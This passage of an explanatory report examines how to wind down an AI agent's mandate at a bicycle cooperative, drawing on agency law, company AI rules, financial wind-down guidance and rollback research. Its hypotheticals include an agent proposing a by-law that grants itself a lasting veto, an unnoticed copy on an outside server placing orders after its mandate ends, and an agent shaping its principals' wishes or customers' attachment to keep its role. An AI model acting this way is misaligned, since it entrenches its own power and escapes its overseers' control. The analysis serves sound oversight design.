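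The order depends on what the measure counts. The by-law the members adopted changed a page in the rule book but moved no bookings. A measure of changed quantities would therefore rank it below the website's new colour, while a measure of what the cooperative can still do without the agent would rank it near the top. For a wind-down, how hard an effect is to undo and whether it gives the agent a continuing role are probably better guides than its size. The list may also leave out effects, so it should be checked against outside records, just as the agent's list of what it has started should be.

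The cooperative also has to decide what happens if the board never answers. National laws on ratification differ on this. DeMott reports that in Germany the other party to an unauthorised contract can demand an answer, and that two weeks of silence then count as a refusal. An early version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a model code, treated silence as approval, and a later version reversed this. No single default would suit all of an agent's effects. If the board doesn't answer, customers' reminder emails should keep running because people rely on them, but any continuing power for the agent should end.

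### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Companies that build agents also set rules for when their models should ask before acting. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic wants the model to stay within what its principals have asked and authorised it to do. Claude should not take high-stakes actions on its own that they have prohibited or would prohibit if asked, and it should not seek or keep power in unauthorised ways. Anthropic accepts that waiting for an answer can cause long delays, and suggests that Claude work on something else in the meantime or make its choices clear and reversible. A pause is more likely to be worthwhile before a destructive action. If Claude notices that no human knows a process is still running, or that work is continuing on a question already settled, it may close the work down in an orderly way or seek a human's attention.

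The September 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, uses an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope covers the sub-goals a model may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must pause for approval. It also includes a time by which the model must stop unless somebody renews the scope, much like a fixed-term mandate. OpenAI also rules out self-preservation and accumulating resources as goals in their own right. Both companies revise these documents, so a principal should check the version in force when writing a mandate.

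Anthropic's test of what principals would prohibit if asked is a useful addition because it covers cases in which nobody thought to ask. But much of this depends on whether the principal authorised something, and the members did authorise the by-law. An agent that proposed it openly might break neither company's rules on a simple reading, so the answer depends on how good the authorisation was.

Consent can fail in at least four ways. The principal may not have known the material facts, the agent may have shaped what the principal wanted, refusing may have become too burdensome, or the principal may have had no right to grant the permission. Agency law has a good deal of material on missing facts and burdensome refusals. Combining the four into a test for an agent's lasting effects is a synthesis, and no court or regulator seems to have adopted it.

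### Approval without the facts

DeMott writes that a principal can ratify an unauthorised act only if it knows all the material facts, and that open-ended approval is ineffective. Her example is *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled a car accident victim's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client then recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that by taking this money he had approved the settlement. The court did not accept that he had clearly done so, because nothing in the fund's paperwork indicated that payment would have this effect.

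When a cooperative signs an acceptance form for its booking software, it doesn't also approve a copy of the agent on somebody else's server.

A principal may knowingly take a chance, however. If a principal knows facts that would lead a reasonable person to investigate, and approves the act without investigating, it bears the risk. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on the Restatement for this exception in *Flemming Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), a case about unwanted text messages. In the Restatement's illustration, an agent buys a chandelier without authority. The principal knows it came out of an old building but approves the purchase without inspecting it, and so has no grounds for complaint if the chandelier needs expensive rewiring.

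The court also limited the exception. Click Media, a marketing company, knew that its contractor might advertise by text message, and its contract required the contractor to obey the law. The court held that Click Media had not ratified the contractor's unlawful messages, because a common form of marketing is not a warning sign. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, is worded even more strictly, requiring a "conscious and affirmative decision" with full knowledge of all relevant events.

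By analogy, a board that knows its agent makes backups has not agreed to one that can act by itself. A board that approves a list of 400 effects without reading it has probably accepted some ordinary disappointments, such as an untidy database, but not anything the list left out. But these rules protect principals from liability. A board that wants to know what it owns should investigate long before a court would expect it to.

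For a lasting effect, the material facts would usually include who relies on it, how difficult or expensive it would be to end now and a year later, and whether the agent or its provider keeps any role in it. A board that had seen only the supplier contract's monthly price would not have meaningfully consented to the exit fee, even if the fee was on page nine.

### A wish the agent shaped

An agent that needs approval has a reason to influence the people who can grant it. On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers an AI whose programmers can exempt certain consequences from its impact penalty. He thinks the AI must not prefer to have more exemptions, and must not look for consequences that the programmers would exempt by mistake. Otherwise it would benefit whenever they misunderstood a consequence. He also expects such an AI to have a reason to influence which tasks they give it, since some tasks would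 carry a smaller penalty.

It is hard to say when an agent has influenced people too much, because advice is supposed to change what people want. The members may never have thought about controlling software changes until the agent suggested it, and they may have been right to listen. A rule that rejected every wish an agent had influenced would make the agent useless as an adviser.

In a related case, where a principal consents to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, the American Law Institute requires the agent to have acted in good faith, disclosed the material facts it knew or should have known, and otherwise dealt fairly. Disclosure alone would not be enough for a capable AI agent, which could influence the board without saying anything false by choosing when to raise a subject and which alternatives to list. As a check, somebody else could argue the opposite case, perhaps the technician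 or an agent from another provider. If the members still want the same thing after hearing it, it matters much less who had the idea.

### When refusing costs too much

Keeping a benefit shows a principal's consent only if the principal could have refused it. In *Wing v. Lederer* (1966), Philip Lederer's part-time yardman was supposed to recommend somebody to look after a maple tree. The tree surgeon who came sprayed, pruned and fed several trees over the summer of 1964 without speaking to the Lederers, then sent a bill for $500. He argued that the yardman had hired him and that Lederer had ratified the hiring by keeping the benefit. A trial court awarded him $250, but the Illinois Appellate Court reversed the award. Lederer had learned of the extra work only after it was finished, and the pruning could not be undone.

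An agent's principal will often be in Lederer's position. If the cooperative keeps using the pricing model after the twelfth month, or renews the agent's mandate, this may only show that it has no other way to set its prices. Choosing the simpler model at the start would have cost less than removing the agent does now. A board that renews under this pressure has made a sensible decision, but the renewal is little evidence of whether it wanted to depend on the agent.

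Every choice means giving something up, so the fact that the board would lose something by refusing doesn't by itself invalidate its consent. The reason for the loss seems to matter. If the board would lose a lot only because good prices are valuable, it faces an ordinary business decision. If it would lose a lot because of something the agent did earlier without asking, the agent has in effect already made the decision.

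The cooperative can keep such an effect without approving how it came about. DeMott describes a case in which an agent lends the principal's money without authority to a borrower who then becomes insolvent. The principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover some of the money. In American law this does not release the agent from liability, because the principal was only trying to avoid a loss. An AI agent has no money to pay damages, but the difference between keeping an effect and approving how it came about is still worth recording at a handover. A later board that reads "kept because replacement would take four months" will know to look for a replacement, which it would not know from "approved".

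### Permission the principal cannot give

Under the Restatement, a person can act through an agent only if they would have the legal capacity to do the same thing in person. If the cooperative may not sell its customers' repair histories to an insurer, it may not authorise its agent to sell them either. A well-informed, unhurried board vote would not change this, because what the cooperative owes its customers does not depend on what it wants.

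The problem also arises inside an organisation. The agent may send its requests to the technician because she answers quickly, but only the board can approve a three-year contract, so the agent has no good reason to treat her answer as the cooperative's. The mandate should name who can approve which kinds of effect. Otherwise the agent will tend to learn who says yes, even though nobody intended it to.

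### The vote on the by-law

The members adopted the by-law themselves, so ratification is the wrong comparison. The rule on disloyal conduct is closer, because the agent proposed a power for itself. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* describes a similar rule for companies, in which shareholders can clear an otherwise disloyal act only with full disclosure and "knowing and uncoerced assent".

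Suppose the members voted in the third month, after one shop had broken the booking page for everybody. The most important fact was that the agent's mandate would end in nine months, and nobody else could then give the approval the by-law requires. If the agent did not mention this, the members consented to a safeguard for the rest of the year and probably did not think about what would happen afterward. They might also have preferred approval by two shops if anybody had suggested it. The agent drafted the text and was their only technical adviser, so it influenced the vote considerably, even if its motives were good.

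In the third month, the members could easily have refused, because the shops could have gone on without a rule or written a different one. Had the agent waited until the eleventh month, when it alone understood the software, the members might have felt unable to say no, and their vote would have counted for less as consent.

Whether the members had the right to grant this power depends on the cooperative's statutes and local law. Members can normally make rules about their own software. It is more doubtful that they can give a permanent veto to something that is not a member and cannot be held to account by them.

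On these assumptions, the vote justifies the agent's veto during the mandate but gives little support to a veto afterwards. Even if the agent had disclosed everything and the members had knowingly voted for a permanent veto, members who joined later would not have consented to it.

### May this year's members bind next year's?

Organisations often bind their successors. A board that signs a ten-year lease commits its future members, and few would call this illegitimate. If no board could bind its successors, nobody would lend the cooperative money. So a rule that consent expires whenever the membership changes would be far too strong.

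The Restatement has a narrower rule that fits the by-law better. A principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, whatever the two have agreed. The main exception is a power held as security for the holder's own interest, such as a lender's power to sell a borrower's property. An AI agent has no such interest to protect. Revoking in breach of an agreement might still cost the principal money, but the agent's power ends. This suggests treating commitments to outsiders differently from commitments to the agent. The cooperative may bind next year's members to a supplier on tolerable terms, but it should not be able to bind them to keep taking instructions from the agent, because the wind-down duty is meant to end the agent's position.

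Governments have a related practice around elections. Australia's caretaker conventions apply from the dissolution of the House of Representatives until the result is clear or, if the government changes, until the new one takes office. Ordinary administration continues, but ministers avoid significant appointments, major contracts and major policy decisions that would commit an incoming government. If a contract cannot wait, the minister can consult the opposition, or officials can include a clause that lets the next government terminate it. In the United Kingdom, ministers similarly postpone decisions that a new government might want to take differently, unless the delay would harm the national interest or waste public money.

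The cooperative could adopt a caretaker period for the agent's last two months. The agent would keep the bookings running but would make no new commitment that outlasts the mandate, unless the board approved it or the contract allowed an early exit. It would also not propose rules about its own role. This would guard against commitments rushed through at the end, and the list of commitments would stop growing while people prepared the handover.

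The comparison fails in some important respects. A caretaker government holds back because voters may be about to choose somebody else, and nobody yet has the authority to decide for the successor, but the cooperative's board is usually still there in the last two months and can say yes. The conventions also apply to the government, which is closer to the principal than to the agent. They are not law, and they work mainly because ministers expect criticism if they ignore them. An agent has no comparable reason to fear criticism, so the cooperative would have to enforce its version through spending limits and permissions.

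A caretaker period would also have come too late to affect a by-law from the third month or a contract signed in the sixth. The mandate has to limit such early commitments, for instance by ending all the agent's powers on its last day and requiring a board vote for contracts that run more than six months past that day. The members could then vote again on the approval rule for software changes some months after the agent has gone, when they have tried working without the agent and it has no part in the discussion.

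## What is owed to customers and others who rely on the work?

The cooperative's members can repeal their by-law because it mainly binds them. They have less freedom with a customer who left her bicycle at a shop on Monday, relying on the agent's promise to have it ready by Friday. She is a third party, someone the agent's work affects who is neither the agent nor its principal. Suppliers, couriers and other firms' agents can also be third parties.

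Suppose the mandate ends on Wednesday and the board wants an empty calendar. The cooperative could easily delete the customer's booking and put its records back in order, but she has already gone two days without a bicycle and turned down an appointment elsewhere, and she can't undo either. The board's wish to end the arrangement is therefore not enough to justify deleting the booking, because she would bear the consequences of a decision in which she had no say.

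Desai and Riedl write that if the law always favoured principals, a principal would keep the profitable contracts its agent had made and disown the bad ones. Third parties could then never rely on agents, and principals would lose most of the benefit of having them. The cooperative has had that benefit for a year, because customers brought in their bicycles without asking whether a human had confirmed the booking.

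People deserve this protection only if it was reasonable for them to rely on the agent's work. Most customers would notice the mistake if the agent quoted €6 for a full service, but nobody outside the shop could tell that a quote of €60 should have been €95. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur who honoured the prices his AI tools had misquoted to customers.

### Closing 240 open repairs

There seem to be four ways to close an obligation: complete it, transfer it to somebody else, compensate the person for not getting it, or cancel it. This list is a synthesis, though financial regulators and database researchers both use parts of it. With invented numbers, the second effect on the cooperative's list might divide like this:

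| Way of closing | When it fits | Open repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The shop can still do what the agent promised at a bearable cost | 196 |
| Transfer | Another shop can do it equally well and the customer agrees | 28 |
| Compensate | Nobody can do it as promised and the customer has lost something | 10 |
| Cancel | The customer has lost nothing or no longer wants the repair | 6 |

The cooperative should usually try them in this order, because each one leaves the customer further from what the agent promised her. But she may prefer a refund to a late repair, so it is worth asking her.

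The mechanics can complete most of the repairs without the agent, but they need a list of open jobs with the price, date and any special promise for each. Somebody also has to tell customers when their bicycles are ready. If the agent quoted €60 instead of €95, completing the job at the lower price costs the shop €35. If the shop cancelled the job, the customer would have to pay that €35 at another shop and wait again, so the shop should normally honour the quote.

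A customer doesn't have to agree to the technician taking over the agent's correspondence about her repair, because her arrangement was with the shop all along. But if the shop has lost its mechanic and wants to send her bicycle to another shop across town, she should have a choice. The other shop also needs room for the work, since customers would still face delays if 28 repairs went to a shop that can manage five.

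The ten customers in the third row might be waiting for a part that the manufacturer no longer makes. They should get their deposits back and compensation for the wasted weeks, such as the cost of hiring a bicycle. Contract or consumer law may entitle them to more. The last six might have booked for next month and then changed their minds, in which case the cooperative can cancel and return any deposit.

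The other 2,760 customers have no open repairs, but some may have guarantees on finished ones. The cooperative needs records of those guarantees, or it will learn about them only when a customer complains and shows it an old email.

### What happens to the customers' data

Each of the four ways needs some customer data. A shop needs the customer's contact details and the history of the job to finish a repair. A second shop that takes over needs the same information, but probably not five years of purchases. The cooperative should keep these records in its own account and remove the agent's access to them. It should also delete the copies in the agent's memory and on the outside server, once it has checked that they contain nothing it still needs for an open repair or an investigation.

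Customers can complain months after the agent is wound down, so the cooperative should not delete everything on the last day. It should not keep everything forever either, because the logs that help with a wind-down may also contain names and addresses. It needs a retention period for these logs, which depends on the data protection law where it operates. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a backup cannot undo a disclosure, and deletion cannot fully undo one either. If the agent sent customers' addresses to an outside mailing service, the cooperative can ask the service to delete them, but cannot be sure that nobody has used them.

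### How a financial firm closes

Financial regulators have dealt with similar problems for years. In its *Wind-down Planning Guide* (2024), the United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority describes a plan that lets a firm stop its regulated business with minimal harm to clients, counterparties and markets. The guide does not itself oblige a firm to have such a plan.

Its main chapter, *The concept and process of wind-down planning* (2016), asks firms to plan while business is normal. The governing body approves the plan, and a named person makes sure the firm reviews it periodically and after any major change, such as a new line of business. The wind-down starts when the governing body formally decides on it and ends when the FCA cancels the firm's permission. In between, the firm should normally take no new clients. It has to work out how quickly it can conclude open transactions and return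 clients' money, and whether other firms have the capacity to take its customers. It also needs to keep the staff and computer systems needed to close, and to provide for complaints that arrive after it closes.

The FCA's *Quick Reference Guide* (2016, updated June 2026) says that a firm's duty to treat customers fairly, or the stricter Consumer Duty where it applies, continues during the wind-down. It also warns firms not to leave the decision to wind down so late that they can no longer afford an orderly closure. *Wind-down planning for payments services providers and electronic money institutions*, by the Payments Association, a trade body, reports that payment firms that became insolvent between early 2018 and mid-2023 had an average shortfall of 65% in the money they owed to clients.

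Most of this also applies to the cooperative. Suppose each of the 240 customers has paid a €20 deposit into the agent's payment account. The cooperative may then have to return €4,800, and if the agent has been buying parts from the same account, it may have spent that money. The deposits should have gone into a separate account from the start. At the very least, the technician should not close the agent's account until somebody has dealt with the refunds.

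Just as the FCA decides when a firm's wind-down is complete, the cooperative should decide when the agent's is complete, instead of accepting the agent's report that everything is finished.

The ban on new clients fits the cooperative less well, because a closing firm stops serving people, while the cooperative's booking service should continue without the agent. The FCA distinguishes wind-down planning from business continuity planning, which assumes that the firm will carry on. The cooperative needs some of each. Customers can keep booking, provided the agent doesn't promise anything that only it can deliver.

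If the cooperative instead wants to sell the service and its customers to a buyer, it should check that the buyer can look after them. The FCA discourages firms from passing clients to a buyer who may not be able to meet their needs, according to *FCA publishes further guidance for firms selling client banks*, a summary by the law firm Herrington Carmichael.

### An order from an agent that has already left

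Suppose the technician missed the copy on the outside server. On the Monday after the mandate ends, the copy orders €4,000 of bicycle chains from a supplier that has filled the agent's orders all year. The supplier ships them the same day. Can the cooperative refuse to pay because the agent no longer had any authority?

If the agent were a person, the answer would probably be no. Agency law distinguishes actual authority, which depends on what the principal has told the agent, from apparent authority, which depends on what the third party reasonably believes. The American Law Institute requires that this belief trace to something the principal said or did, such as paying the agent's earlier orders without complaint. After actual authority ends, apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is still authorised, and nobody has given this supplier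 a reason to doubt it.

A related rule applies even when the principal never presented anyone as its agent. If the principal carelessly leads others to believe that someone acts for it, or knows they believe this and takes no reasonable steps to correct them, it can be liable to anyone who justifiably acts on that belief and is worse off as a result.

Kleinberger (2011) writes in an agency law textbook that a computer program cannot legally be an agent, so these rules, like those on ratification, apply to software only by analogy. This might not help the cooperative much, because a court could treat the order as the cooperative's own. Desai and Riedl cite the case of Air Canada, which was liable after its customer service software promised a price the airline did not want to offer.

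The cooperative could have prevented the problem by telling the supplier. An older legal treatise, in its section on *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, says that a principal must notify everyone who has dealt with the agent and anyone else likely to be misled because they know about the agency. No notice is needed when an agent was authorized to do only a single act and has done it. That exception would not cover an AI agent that has bought supplies for a year.

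The cooperative should therefore send a notice to each supplier and each customer with an open repair, and post it on its website for everyone else. The notice should come from an address the agent never controlled. It should give the date the agent's authority ends, name the new contact, and confirm that earlier orders still stand, since ending an agent's authority does not cancel what it has already agreed. The notice also protects the cooperative against undiscovered copies of the agent, because a supplier who has read it should refuse orders from them.

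The timing takes some judgement. The FCA's *Further topics* (2016) warns that news of a closure can make suppliers demand full payment and clients default, so firms should prepare their messages in advance. The cooperative is not closing, and its message should say so in the first sentence.

### Repairing an action without restoring the past

When the cooperative does have to reverse something, database research offers a useful model. A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing, so one that fails halfway leaves no trace in the data. This works for a bank transfer that takes a fraction of a second but is impractical for a process that lasts days, because other people need to use the same records in the meantime.

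In their 1987 paper *Sagas*, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long transaction into short ones. As Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues explain in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), each short transaction has a compensating operation that can undo its effects. Suppose an agent has to book a flight (T₁), a hotel (T₂) and a car (T₃), and no car is available. The sequence is then

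T₁, T₂, T₃ fails, C₂, C₁

where C₂ cancels the hotel and C₁ cancels the flight. The agent works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

A compensating transaction undoes the meaning of an earlier action but does not necessarily restore the original state, according to *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas*. If a shop charges a customer €80 and then refunds her, she has her €80 back, but her statement has two new lines and the bank may have charged her an overdraft fee in between. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* covers compensation ranging from a plain undo to repairs designed for a particular application.

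This suits a wind-down better than restoring an old copy of the data, since it leaves other people's later work in place. But the repair has to reach people as well as records. Suppose the agent told a customer that her bicycle would be ready on Friday at nine, and she took the morning off work. A second email can correct what she believes, but she has still lost the morning. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate message to outsiders in their least reversible class, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. In their draft labels, that class contains 115 of 536 tools.

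Even money can be hard to return. Suppose the agent refunds a customer €300 instead of €30. He had complained about a scratched frame, so he reasonably takes the money as a settlement and spends it on new wheels. The cooperative may have a legal claim to the extra €270, but taking it back would leave him to find money he no longer has. It could let him pay in instalments or write off the loss. Writing it off seems fair for a sum like this, since the mistake was on the cooperative's side.

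### Systems that undo what agents do

Chan and colleagues' *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes rollback infrastructure, which would let people void or undo an agent's actions or ask somebody else to do so. Banks already void fraudulent payments, for example. Rollbacks could also protect third parties by removing a harmful message before it spreads between agents.

One of their suggestions largely avoids the problem of good faith. Two users could let their agents trade on condition that an independent party may reverse the deal if one agent turns out to have manipulated the other. Neither user could then reasonably treat the deal as final before the independent party has checked it. But most of the cooperative's customers never agreed to such a condition.

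Chan and colleagues expect merchants to resist rollbacks, because demand would be hard to predict if customers' agents could reverse orders at any time. Some harms, such as physical injuries, cannot be undone and need to be prevented or compensated instead. Chan and colleagues also worry about moral hazard, because people who can easily reverse an agent's mistakes have less reason to supervise it, while whoever runs the rollback system bears the cost. Insurance premiums or deductibles might restore some of that incentive to supervise. For the same reason, the cooperative should pay for most of the reversals it requests. Otherwise it could let the agent make any promises for a year and leave customers to pay for the corrections.

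Systems that support rollback are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works.

Perera and colleagues built a system that logs every tool call an agent makes. If a call fails permanently and the system finds no alternative, it runs the matching cancellations for the earlier calls in the log. On simulated airline customer service tasks, an agent with this system succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the same kind of agent without it. In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people in turn, then cancel the first two bookings when the third was made to fail. It did so in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in none of three with the stronger GPT-5.4. The same kind of agent without the system failed every time with both models. Three runs are too few to show that the stronger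 model is worse at this, but they suggest that a better model will not automatically undo its earlier actions.

The system also treats a tool as having no side effects if it cannot find a way to compensate for them. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. A wind-down should not rely on it, because the actions that nobody can compensate for, such as sending an email, are often the ones that customers have acted on. A handover should list these actions first.

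An agent can also undo too much. Perera and colleagues compared their system with SagaLLM, which plans the whole task and its compensations in advance. They used a version of SagaLLM whose code they had to repair. In one scheduling test, when they removed the limits on how much text SagaLLM could process and how often it could replan, it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. In a real shop, some of those compensations might have undone customers' appointments.

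### Holding back what nobody can take back

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) says compensation is weaker than prevention when payments, messages or disclosures are irreversible. In *Atomix* (2026), Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues built a system on this principle. It lets an agent make reversible bookings immediately but holds an irreversible action, such as a confirmation email, until the related steps have succeeded. If a step fails, the system cancels the bookings and discards the email.

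They tested it on a task that could go wrong for five reasons, such as a tool failure or a timeout, and ran 100 trials for each. In all 500 trials, the email should not have gone out.

| Method | Emails that went out anyway |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classified | 300 |

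In another 500 trials where the email was supposed to go out, every method sent it. Two older techniques also stopped all the invalid emails once Mohammadi and colleagues had set them up for the email tool, so the protection comes from holding the message back rather than from anything specific to Atomix. The last row shows how much this protection depends on somebody classifying each action correctly.

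Atomix did less well at finishing ordinary work. On 30 simulated retail tasks with a 30% chance of a fault at each call, it completed 57% cleanly, about the same as restarting from checkpoints (53%). The other methods completed between 0% and 7%. Real tools presumably fail less than 30% of the time.

Holding back an agent's effects works for minutes or perhaps hours. The cooperative's agent could not have held its confirmation emails until the end of the twelfth month, because customers need a confirmation before they bring in their bicycles. A system like Atomix can reduce how many mistaken promises an agent leaves behind, but most of the promises made to the 240 customers with open repairs were correct, and the cooperative still has to keep those.

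### Customers who rely on this particular agent

The customers discussed so far rely on a service that somebody else can provide, but some will have come to rely on the agent itself. One customer might have written to it every week for months about restoring his father's bicycle, and might not want to start again with a stranger.

The customer's reliance on the agent deserves some consideration, and a transition would provide it. The cooperative could tell him a month in advance, give him a copy of the correspondence and the parts list, and introduce him to a mechanic who has read both. If the agent agreed to a price for the restoration, the shop should honour it. But he has no claim to keep the agent in place, any more than a patient can stop a doctor from retiring.

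Customers and other third parties can be owed performance, time or money, but not the agent's continued position. If customers' attachment could extend an agent's mandate, an agent that wanted to stay, or that somebody had rewarded for customer loyalty, would have an incentive to make customers attached to it.

It is easy to put a customer in the wrong group, because she may say she depends on the agent when she depends on a service it provides. Suppose a blind customer books by speaking to the agent because the website doesn't work with her screen reader. She needs to be able to book by voice, and the cooperative should keep that available through another system or a telephone line. One way to decide which group a customer belongs in is to ask whether she would still lose anything important if somebody else did the same things for her. This is like the replacement test, but it measures the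 customer's loss instead of the principal's.

Occasionally only the agent can finish a job in time, perhaps because it is halfway through a complicated warranty claim with a manufacturer. The board could then extend the agent's mandate for that claim alone, with a fixed end date and no power to make new commitments. The FCA similarly expects a closing firm to keep the employees it needs to close. If the board has stopped the agent because it no longer trusts it, a person should take over the claim, even if that takes longer, and the cooperative should compensate the customer for the delay.

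## What should happen to knowledge the agent has passed on?

The third effect on the cooperative's list is a manual and the staff the agent trained. Both will keep affecting the shops after the agent has gone, which is usually what the cooperative wanted. A receptionist can't unlearn what the agent taught her about rescheduling repairs in the way that the cooperative can refund a customer's deposit. But an agent can also pass on mistakes, confidential details and habits nobody asked for.

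What the cooperative can do about this depends partly on where the knowledge is. It seems useful to separate four carriers, although this division is a synthesis and not an established scheme:

| Carrier | Example at the cooperative | How far recall is possible |
|---|---|---|
| People | A receptionist who has learned to reschedule repairs | Not at all |
| Documents | The manual | The cooperative can withdraw its own copies, but not those that others have saved |
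| The agent's stored memory | Notes on customers and past repairs | Mostly, if somebody also finds the summaries and backups |
| Data and models derived from the agent's output | A smaller model trained on the agent's emails | The cooperative can delete the data, but may have to train the model again without it |

Taking knowledge back from people would be wrong even if it were possible. The receptionist has combined what the agent taught her with what she already knew, and now uses it in her own work. If the agent taught her something false, somebody should correct it. If the agent told her something she should not know, such as a colleague's medical history, the cooperative can only ask her to keep it to herself.

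### Skills and secrets

Employment law has a similar problem when a worker changes jobs. Courts in many countries let her take her general skill and experience with her, but not her employer's confidential information. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1986, a sales manager had left to sell chickens from vans in competition with his old employer. The court allowed him to use what he knew about its customers, routes and prices, because after the job ended the law protected only trade secrets and similar information. One factor in deciding whether information was protected was how easily it could be separated from what the employee was free to use. Courts are stricter with an employee who copies out a customer list before leaving.

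What the agent taught staff about running a booking desk is general skill, so they may use it at the cooperative or anywhere else, even after the agent's mandate has ended.

The line between general skill and confidential information is also a reasonable way to sort the agent's memory. Knowing that brake repairs take longer on older bicycles is close to general skill, while a customer's address and the supplier's private discount are confidential. If the same agent goes on to work for a rival chain of shops, it should not take the address or the discount with it.

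But employment law is no basis for giving the agent a right to keep what it learned. Courts protect a worker's general skill largely because she cannot leave it behind and needs it to earn a living. An agent doesn't need to earn a living, and the cooperative can often delete its memory without damaging the underlying model. The cooperative and the agent's provider should therefore settle in their contract whether the provider may reuse the general lessons. The comparison with a worker is closer if the provider has trained the model on the cooperative's records, because skill and secrets may then be as hard to separate as they are in a person.

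Employment law also deals mostly with what the worker takes away, while a wind-down has to deal with what the agent leaves behind as well. An instruction in the manual can contain no secrets and still be wrong.

### A test for knowledge

A better test for what should stay is whether the recipients can check, use, correct and reject the knowledge without the agent. They can check it if they can find out from records or by trying it whether it is true. They can use it if they understand it well enough to act on it. To correct it, they must know which part to change, and to reject it, they must know what else depends on it.

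This test is stricter than asking whether the knowledge is true. If nobody understands a correct instruction, people will either follow it for too long when circumstances change or drop it without knowing what it was for. The test also differs from asking whether the recipients are happy with what they learned, since the agent may have shaped what they want.

The test should require that somebody other than the agent can check the knowledge without spending more time or money than the decision justifies. The receptionist doesn't have to check it herself, since hardly anybody checks most of what they know. A patient takes antibiotics without reading the trials, but she could ask another doctor, and the trials exist independently of the doctor who wrote the prescription.

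### 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by a model it had not released. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, in 372 groups. Outside mathematicians had the results but could not question the model, and the cooperative is in roughly the same position once its agent has retired.

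Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the mathematical manuscripts OpenAI published came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can rerun the check without trusting OpenAI or its model. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

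OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

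A Lean proof is not a complete answer, because it establishes only the statement somebody has written in Lean. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean version did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. But a mathematician who studied only the paper would not have read the proof that the computer checked.

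Somebody also has to run the check. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists 38 groups of results from the October release and labels the headline result as formalised in 19 of them, but a label doesn't mean that anyone compiled the code. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of OpenAI's projects and found that 40% of the proofs became smaller without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Lean's main library, which people largely wrote. A reader trying to learn the method would have to work out which steps mattered.

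Other AI systems can help check the unformalised proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a tool called OSVerify that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Outside experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's reviewers had missed, though the main conclusions survived. In another case, an OpenAI model repaired a proof and three reviews by OpenAI's systems found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it. This suggests that the check should come from outside the system that produced the work. Even that may not be enough, because in a third case twelve rounds of checking by models from two companies missed an error that OSVerify found.

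Being able to check a proof is also different from being able to use it. A mathematician can build on a theorem that Lean has verified without following its proof, but she cannot easily adapt a proof she does not understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Readability varies, and some mathematicians were much more positive about the release.

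None of this shows where an idea came from. OpenAI had earlier released ten results. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it says it helped formalise the proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness, which gives people somebody to contact about a mistake. But experts told Scientific American that two of the results used existing ideas without citing them properly. Similarly, the cooperative's staff could verify every instruction in the manual without discovering that the agent had taken some from a competitor's confidential handbook.

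### The manual and the trained staff

The cooperative can check much of the manual against its own records, although the manual has no Lean proof. Suppose the agent wrote an instruction in March never to book electric bicycles on Mondays, because the battery supplier delivered on Tuesdays. In November the supplier starts delivering on Fridays. Staff will probably keep turning customers away on Mondays unless the manual also gives the date and the reason, which would let anyone see that the instruction is out of date.

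So before the agent is wound down, it should note beside each important instruction the reason for the instruction, the records it is based on and any other instructions that depend on it. These notes would make the manual longer and most staff would skip them, but the technician will need them when something changes. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a similar system for mathematics, which links each statement in Lean to the corresponding statement in the paper so that the author can confirm that they mean the same thing.

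The cooperative cannot check everything. If 20 of the manual's 200 instructions are wrong, a person who checks 20 at random has about an 11% chance of missing them all. It seems better to check every instruction about refunds, safety or personal data, and to sample the rest.

The staff need to rehearse without the agent, as with pricing, by moving a booking, refunding a deposit and dealing with a customer whose bicycle is not ready. Someone the agent did not train should try the same tasks using only the manual. If the trained staff succeed and the newcomer fails, the staff know things that are missing from the manual, and the cooperative could lose that knowledge when they leave.

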